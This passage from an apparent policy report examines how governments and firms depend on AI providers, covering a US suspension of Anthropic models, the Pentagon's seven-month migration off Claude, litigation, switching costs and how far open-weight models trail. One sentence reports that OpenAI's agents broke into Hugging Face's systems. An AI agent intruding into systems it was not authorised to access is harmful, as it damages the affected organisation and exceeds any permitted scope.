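### How allies responded

Britain spent the first weekend lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the few organisations to test both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but this work did not protect Britain from the suspension. The minister also pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware.

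The New Statesman warned that if such blocks became frequent, British companies building on American models would fall behind their American rivals. The June suspension did not have that effect, because the Americans lost Fable 5 too. They came closest to an advantage with Mythos 5, which the US government cleared American organisations to use while overseas partners waited.

The order overshadowed the AI discussions at the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter (2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European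 Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the United States was "inaugurating an era" of using its AI as a weapon against allies. Renda's description fits the order's terms better than it fits what is known of its purpose.

At the summit the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick's letter used the same phrase for the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5, all of which were American. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for access when the controls ended. Such a scheme could restore access and still increase American leverage, because Washington would decide whom to approve and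 could remove one country or company without affecting the others.

### How much the episode can prove

The suspension is strong evidence that a government can cut off access to a model quickly. One department, acting without a review by other agencies, deprived users in every country of a working model in an evening. The suspension is much weaker evidence of how much leverage this gives a government over other states, because the United States asked no foreign government for anything. Britain could not have ended the cutoff by making a concession, so the fact that it made none does not show how it would respond to a real threat.

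The order may still have made future threats more believable to governments that had assumed Washington would never cut off allied customers. But it also made American promises of continued access harder to believe, because Britain had cooperated and lost access anyway, and the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Governments therefore have more reason to invest in alternatives than to make concessions.

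The suspension was a very mild test of dependence. Three days was too short for any organisation to have dismissed its experts or rebuilt its systems around Fable 5. Every other Anthropic model stayed available, as did those of OpenAI and Google. In terms of the earlier cost example, this was closer to one American supplier withdrawing than to an order covering all of them, and milder still because Anthropic's customers lost only its newest models. However, Commerce could easily send the same kind of letter to other American AI companies. On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after only a request.

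## How far AI is built into governments and firms, and what it costs to switch

Unlike Fable 5's users, the Pentagon had time to build its work around Anthropic's Claude models before President Trump ordered the government to drop them in February 2026. Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days, but the Pentagon took more than seven months. Those agencies mostly used Claude as a chatbot or coding assistant, while the Pentagon's contractors had built it into the software that staff used to run a war.

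### Five layers of dependence

AI is easiest to replace when people use it through a chat window. An employer can open accounts with another company in a day. Staff lose their saved conversations and any custom assistants they have set up, and have to learn how the new model behaves.

Software can also send requests to a model automatically through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for messages between programs. An insurer's software, for example, might send each incoming letter to a model and get back a category. To switch providers, an engineer changes the address, access key and model name in the software. This can take an afternoon because many AI companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, though models differ in how much text they accept and how they return structured data.

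Checking that the new model does the job well takes longer. Firms write detailed instructions, called prompts, and adjust them until one model reliably gives the answers they want. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. How well a layout worked for one model did little to predict how well it worked for another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to layout, but a firm can only find out by testing.

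Suppose an insurer switching AI models has 40 prompts and, for each one, 200 past cases with known correct answers. Running the 8,000 cases on the new model takes a few hours. If six prompts do badly, someone who understands insurance has to rewrite them. A firm that never collected test cases has to collect them first, and a hospital or army may also need outside approval for the new system. AI companies regularly retire old models, usually with months of notice, so many firms have already made such a switch.

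An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps using other software, so it needs accounts, permission to read or change files, and records of its earlier work. When a firm replaces an agent, its security staff have to decide again what the new one may access. Notes kept as text are easy to move, but searchable archives are harder. Many systems store each document as a list of numbers produced by one company's model. Another company's model produces different numbers, so a firm that switches has to process the whole archive again. If the firm paid a provider to train a customised model, it usually can't take that model with it.

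Dependence is deepest where staff no longer know how to do the work. If no other model can do it either, the firm has to recruit and train people, which engineers can't speed up much.

### What governments have signed up to

Many governments have announced agreements with AI companies, but the announcements show little about how hard it would be to leave. Britain signed voluntary memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, when it also made an agreement with Google's cloud business. Actual use came in smaller steps. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that 2,500 staff at Britain's Ministry of Justice would get ChatGPT. Estonia planned to give about 20,000 secondary school pupils an education version of ChatGPT from September 2025. Nearly all of these staff and pupils use the AI through a chat window.

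In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, which would put OpenAI's models into the software that public employees use for records and other office work, starting in 2026. An SAP subsidiary, Delos Cloud, would run the service in German data centres on Microsoft's Azure technology. Running it locally would keep the data in Germany and might make a sudden shutdown harder. But the model and the cloud software both come from American companies, so the US government could press either company to withhold updates.

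Anthropic and several competitors offered their services to each US federal agency for a dollar or less a year. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* found that, of 20 agencies that published lists of their AI uses for 2025, about half mentioned Claude or another Anthropic tool. The share using Anthropic's tools was probably higher, because some agencies did not name the model and others used Claude through a cloud company.

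### How deep Claude went at the Pentagon

Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model that the military approved for its classified networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). In early 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

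Much of this dependence ran through Palantir, a data and defence software firm. It operates the Maven Smart System, which the American military uses to organise intelligence and identify targets. Palantir told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to $1.3 billion in 2025, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Analysts used Maven to collect satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models. Palantir had also built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two people familiar with the matter described this to Reuters, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

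The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic limited its use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

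### Agencies that left in days

Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing agency announced within days that they were dropping Anthropic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). About 100 Treasury engineers had used Anthropic's tools to write code. A spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers had moved "easily" to OpenAI's and Google's tools. The Office of Personnel Management had only been testing Claude and expected no effect on its work.

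The State Department switched the model behind StateChat, which thousands of its staff use to summarise, draft and translate. A person who knew the system told FedScoop that the department had designed it to work with several models, so the change was quick. But the move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 set the cutoff for StateChat's information back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after Trump's order, to move them.

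Finding where a model is used can take time. The health department switched off its Claude accounts immediately, but then asked its divisions to work out which other systems relied on Anthropic. The Pentagon also told its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products.

### Seven months to leave

| User | What Claude did there | Time to stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Early tests of drafting and summarising | Days |
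| Treasury | Coding help for about 100 engineers | Days |
| State Department | Ran the staff chatbot | About a week |
| Pentagon | Worked on classified networks and inside Maven | Just over seven months |

In March the Pentagon's chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin phasing out Anthropic's products. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. An official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built if they switched.

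Some of the delay was deliberate. One technologist said that colleagues were slow to replace Claude because they were still building workflows with it, and the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to stall in the hope of a settlement. On 9 March, while Maven still relied on Claude, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding.

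Michael said on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's products and had finished moving Maven "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. That was 220 days after Hegseth set his deadline and more than five weeks after it passed.

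Even that date may be imprecise. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the work Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses.

### What replaced Claude

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that replacing Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software that lets the Pentagon swap models, so Sankar had an interest in saying the switch went smoothly. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than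 both. In March, however, a contractor had said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

None of these people published measurements, so we can't tell whether the Pentagon ended up with better or worse tools. OpenAI and others released new models during those seven months. When AI models are improving quickly, a user that switches over a long period may end up with a better product than the one it lost, even if the switch itself brought no benefit.

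How a model connects to the work may matter more than which model it is. An official told Vincent (2026) that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with his own Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. He blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which did not let him build agents or connect a model to his inbox. The portal first offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Users like this official could lose any one of these models with little trouble, because the portal allows only limited use.

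The Pentagon chose to make the seven-month switch, and Claude kept running during it. If Anthropic had been able to withdraw Claude overnight, the Pentagon would have lost the only AI company in its classified cloud just before a war, and Stanley estimates that it would have needed more than a month to begin a transition. The ministry in the earlier example would lose 104 units over two years if it had to wait seven months for a substitute, compared with 72 for a three-month wait. The Pentagon avoided most of that kind of loss by using Claude until the replacements were ready.

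The episode also shows that the Pentagon's deep dependence on Claude gave Anthropic little bargaining power. The Pentagon relied on Claude in wartime and still preferred a costly migration to accepting two restrictions on its use. Three other American companies were willing to sell it models, and the government could punish Anthropic far more than Anthropic could punish the government. A foreign ministry that relied on Claude would have the same migration problem but would lack that power to punish Anthropic.

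### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation, ruling that it was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate it. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model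 afterwards, and it did not require a finding of malice. In effect, the court treated a supplier's influence over a model as a security risk in itself, which is close to what European officials fear about American suppliers.

The exclusion therefore stays in force for the Pentagon, and it also covers defence contract work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Hegseth at first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the surviving duty is narrower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to find, report and stop using Anthropic's products in government work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions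 get in the government's way.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision as of 20 November.

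### Firms buy from several providers but rarely move work

Most large companies have more than one AI supplier. In early 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that 81 percent of the 100 chief information officers it surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. But few firms change providers outright. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, Menlo Ventures reported that 11 percent of the builders it surveyed had switched providers in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to newer models from the same company and 23 percent had changed nothing. Both surveys had small samples, and both firms have invested in AI providers, Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic.

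These results fit together if companies use different models for different jobs. A firm might write code with Claude, answer customers with ChatGPT and search documents with Gemini. If it has never tested one model on another's work, losing a provider still stops one of these jobs, even though the firm counts as a user of three model families. To judge how exposed a firm is, we would need to know how many of its important tasks have a second model that has already passed the firm's tests, which neither survey measured.

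Agents will probably make switching providers harder, but most firms were still at an early stage with them in mid-2025. In McKinsey's survey of almost 2,000 people, *The State of AI in 2025*, 23 percent said their organisation was expanding its use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said theirs was experimenting with them. No more than 10 percent reported expanding their use in any one function, such as marketing or IT.

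### What happened when AI stopped

Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half relative to the other countries in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time, so many Italians had probably regained access to ChatGPT.

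*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later version by the same economists, analyzed daily output for more than 36,000 users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier version's headline fall of one half is therefore a shaky basis for estimating the cost of a cutoff. Most of these programmers were also copying text to and from a chat window at the time, so the ban could not show what happens when a firm's own software stops.

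Outages give cleaner evidence about the first hours of a cutoff, because users can't prepare for them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies with fresh news. Some investors had come to rely on the model to read news quickly. But users expect an outage to end within hours and have little reason to switch providers permanently, so outages provide evidence about sensitivity but almost none about vulnerability.

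OpenAI's block on China came closer to a commercial cutoff. In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would block API requests from unsupported places, including mainland China, from 9 July. Within days Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up, were offering free use of their models and help with moving. Customers could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. The offers show that rivals will subsidize customers who have to switch, but not how well the customers' software worked afterwards.

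Users can also evade a block. Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for wording typical of ChatGPT in scientific preprints and found it more often in papers from countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, such as China and Russia. An individual scientist can get around a block to use a chatbot, but a bank or ministry can't run its main systems through a disguised connection. A provider that checks identity documents could also stop much of the evasion by individuals.

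### Are people losing the skills?

Some of the best evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

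The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The doctors may have been busier, or they may have sent different patients for examination without AI. If the effect is real, patients at a hospital that loses its AI after a few months would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

Randomised trials in programming have mostly measured learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. They report that those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, against 67 percent for those without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

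The lesson was a single session, so it can't show whether professionals forget what they already know. It does support the worry that beginners may never acquire the skills they would need if people had to take over from AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect among nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without one, but then did 17 percent worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

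Workers can become reluctant to work without AI before they lose the skill to do so. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pays programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without, and compares the results. In February 2026 it reported that 30 to 50 percent of them were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. These programmers could still work unaided, but if their employer lost access to AI, they would be slower and might look for another job.

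### Which layers resemble earlier technologies

Chat windows and simple API calls are about as easy to replace as the email accounts that Nayara and the Court's prosecutor replaced within days. Treasury and the State Department left Claude about as quickly. An organization can replace these tools on its own if an equally capable seller is willing to serve it.

Tuned prompts and agents resemble a phone platform more closely. Huawei had to rebuild what others had made on top of Google's services, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Rebuilding prompts and agents should usually be easier than rebuilding a phone platform, because a firm owns most of its prompts and doesn't have to persuade thousands of outside developers to move. Coding models can also do some of the rewriting. Security approval is harder to speed up, and it may take longer than the engineering where a mistake could kill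 someone.

An AI model lacks the network effect that keeps banks on SWIFT, but the software around it can have one. Some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, so an ally that lost Maven would lose a connection as well as a tool, and a better model from another company wouldn't restore that connection. The same could happen in business if companies' agents came to negotiate and pay each other only through one provider's system. Of all the layers, this would be the most like SWIFT, because companies would depend on the system to connect their agents, regardless of how good its models were.

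Lost skills have no close precedent among the earlier cutoffs. A bank without SWIFT could send instructions by fax because its staff still understood payments. ZTE's engineers still knew how to build telecoms equipment and lacked only the parts. An organisation that had handed whole professions to AGI and then lost every capable model could have the money, computers and data and still be unable to do the work. The colonoscopy result and the learning trials are early signs that skills can weaken, but nobody has yet studied an organisation that could no longer do its work without AI. The Pentagon was far from that point after more than a year with Claude, since its staff could still go back to Excel.

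## Falling back on rival, older and open-weight models

The Pentagon could replace Claude with models from three other American companies because the order against Anthropic didn't cover them. A foreign ministry that Washington cut off might lose all four suppliers at once. It would then need a fallback that was good enough for its work and that Washington could not remove.

### Rivals and older models

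A customer who moves from one leading American company to another loses little quality. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, published new scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Six models came first on at least one test. An order covering every American company would remove this fallback. A shortage of computing power could also weaken it if all of one large provider's customers switched to its rivals in the same week.

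An older or smaller model from the same provider is the easiest replacement, because the customer keeps its contract, its accounts and most of its prompts. In June, for example, Anthropic sent Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 in October, while the best open-weight models at the time scored 32. A user who loses only the newest models may therefore do better by staying with the provider. But the provider or its government can remove this fallback with a broader order, and AI companies retire old models anyway.

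### Chinese and European providers

An American order doesn't bind a Chinese provider. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 in October and came first on a test of command-line tasks. But a European ministry that sent its work to a Chinese company's servers would give Beijing the power to cut it off. The ministry's own government might also forbid the move for security reasons.

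Europe has its own supplier in the French company Mistral, which published the weights of its Large 4 model in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Mistral promotes the model for finance work. It came out after the October index, in which no European model led any of the nine tests.

Some national models are built on Chinese ones. Japan's government helped pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model at its launch in March. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was a version of China's DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Both countries can keep using their current models, but their next ones may depend on what Chinese companies publish.

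### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the gap is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published an open model's weights to the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

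Other measures give longer lags, especially for cyber skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, and about seven months on a test of how well models understand the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

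In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported two kinds of test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

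| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | May | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | July | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | July | Almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September | About 7 months |
| Cyber ability, Epoch AI | October | 6–7 months |
| General ability, Raschka | December | 3 months |

Leicht predicted that the gap would grow as AI companies kept their best systems private. So far the measurements show no clear trend. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while AISI found that the cyber lag, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. These figures understate the companies' lead because they count only closed models that the public can use.

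Benchmark scores may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, so that 60 percent of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so the earlier scores may have reflected familiarity with public tests. But the company also added new, harder tests, which produced some of the widest gaps. On a set of scientific research tasks, the best closed model scored 63 percent and the best open one 34. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell how much of the earlier score came from practice on public questions.

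### From months to tasks

METR measures a model by the length of task it can finish half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months and that the best model today handles 16-hour tasks. A fallback that is m months behind then handles tasks that are

2^(−m/4)

times as long. The best model of a year ago, three doublings back, handled two-hour tasks.

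| Fallback's lag | Length of task | Share of today's best | Compared with the best a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.5 hours | 59% | 4.8 times as long |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 50% | 4 times as long |
| 7 months | 4.8 hours | 30% | 2.4 times as long |
| 12 months | 2 hours | 12.5% | The same |

A model's lag on an index may differ from its lag on task length, because a model can answer exam questions well and still fail at a long project. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to measure the lag on task length and found it was about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's general figure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software and so has an interest in a small gap. It also calls its calculation simplified.

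Mozilla estimates that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do. This is less than the formula above would give for a 4.4-month lag, because Mozilla finds that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, more slowly than the formula assumes. At that pace, 4.4 months of progress multiplies task length by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. Mozilla finds that open models improve faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though neither rate is certain enough to support a forecast.

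### Absolute and relative loss

A cutoff causes an absolute loss when a user can no longer do work it needs to do, and a relative loss when the user falls behind others who have kept access. A fallback model can leave the user with almost no absolute loss but a large relative one.

Most office work involves absolute loss. Suppose a tax office uses AI for letters and claims that would each take a person an hour or two. A model seven months behind can attempt tasks that would take a person almost five hours, so it can probably do nearly all of this work, perhaps with more checking. It doesn't matter to the office if a tax office abroad has a better model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. The tax office would suffer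 only if it had been giving its model 10-hour projects, which it would have to split up or hand to staff.

In cyber defence the relative loss matters more, because the defender's safety also depends on which model the attacker has. Suppose a bank's software has 100 hidden flaws. The best model finds 60 of them, the fallback finds 45 of the same 60, and the best model of a year ago found 20. With the fallback, the bank can repair more than twice as many flaws as it could last year, but an attacker with the best model can still get in through the 15 that the fallback missed. If the attacker has only the fallback too, it can't find those 15 either.

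A defender with open-weight models isn't behind criminals who rely on the same models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries. A state with access to unreleased frontier models is a more dangerous opponent.

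Open-weight models already help both attackers and defenders. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Against this kind of attack, a defender gains more from shipping updates quickly than from having a slightly better model.

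It isn't clear how long open-weight models will stay this close on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

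In war, too, a country's loss relative to its rivals matters most, so a provider's threat to leave it a few months behind would worry its defence ministry much more than its tax office.

### What it takes to run a large model

To run a model on its own hardware, an organisation has to fit all the model's weights into the memory of its AI chips. Models such as Kimi K3 have at least 2 trillion parameters, which take up at least 2,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips holds 1,440 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers, which also leaves room for the text it is processing. Engineers can compress the weights to half a byte each, but this usually reduces quality somewhat.

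Many large models use only a small part of their weights to process each token (a word or part of a word). One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights. This saves a lot of computation, but the chips still have to hold the whole model.

Suppose that each server costs $500,000 and lasts four years, and that the pair draws about 37 kilowatts with its cooling. Electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour then comes to about $50,000 a year. Four engineers to keep the system running, secure and up to date cost $150,000 each. The rough yearly bill is:

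| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Two servers | $250,000 |
| Electricity | $50,000 |
| Four engineers | $600,000 |
| Total | $900,000 |

The cost per user depends on what the users do. Suppose the pair produces 5,000 tokens a second and an average answer, including the model's reasoning, takes 1,000. The pair can give 18,000 answers an hour, enough for 3,000 people who each ask six questions an hour, at $300 a year each. If it instead runs agents that work without pause at 50 tokens a second, it can support only 100 of them, at $9,000 a year each. Different assumptions would change these figures a good deal, but agents would still need many times more computing power than people asking questions.

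On these assumptions, a government with 100,000 office staff would need 34 pairs of servers. They would cost about $34 million and draw just over one megawatt, which a mid-sized state can easily manage. The government would have to buy them before a cutoff, though, because other countries would be ordering the same chips once the cutoff began.

Replacing agents across a whole economy would be much harder. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, with enough memory for roughly 750 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model. If it did nothing else and ran each copy as fast as the newer servers do, it could answer about 2.3 million people at a time or run 75,000 agents. The European Union has about 200 million workers. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they could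 run about 3 million agents, but only if they stopped training new models. Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power.

Smaller models need much less hardware. According to Mozilla, the best model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the leader on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below.

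Organisations also find it hard to run open models well. In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached everyday use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Of the respondents, 27 percent cited the cost of computing as a problem, 23 percent the difficulty of hosting and 22 percent a lack of specialist support, while only 17 percent cited the models' performance. Downloaded weights are therefore a poor fallback for an organisation that has never run them. A ministry could instead rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. AISI's estimates suggest this is cheap, at $46 for one long cyber test with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But an American cloud company would have to obey a US government order to cut off service.

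### What governments can still withhold

AISI warns that publishing dangerous models is risky because nobody can recall the weights, but this also protects a country that fears a cutoff, since it can keep using the weights it already has. Other governments can still withhold newer models and the chips needed to run the weights.

Most of the advanced chips outside China are American designs, and Washington has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A country that lost access to new chips could keep running the ones it had, so its capacity would fall over several years as they failed or became too slow.

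American export law has so far not restricted published weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. In 2026 Washington debated a ban on Chinese models and, Mozilla reports, decided against it. Such a ban could still affect foreigners who rent Chinese models from American cloud companies.

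China matters more for this fallback, because its companies make most of the leading open-weight models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, to discuss limits on exports. In a speech later that month, President Xi called for open source and also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, read the speech as a sign that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

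On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the draft, explains that it would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17. Core technology for a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if any of these were true:

- training took at least 10^26 calculations
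- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's leading models

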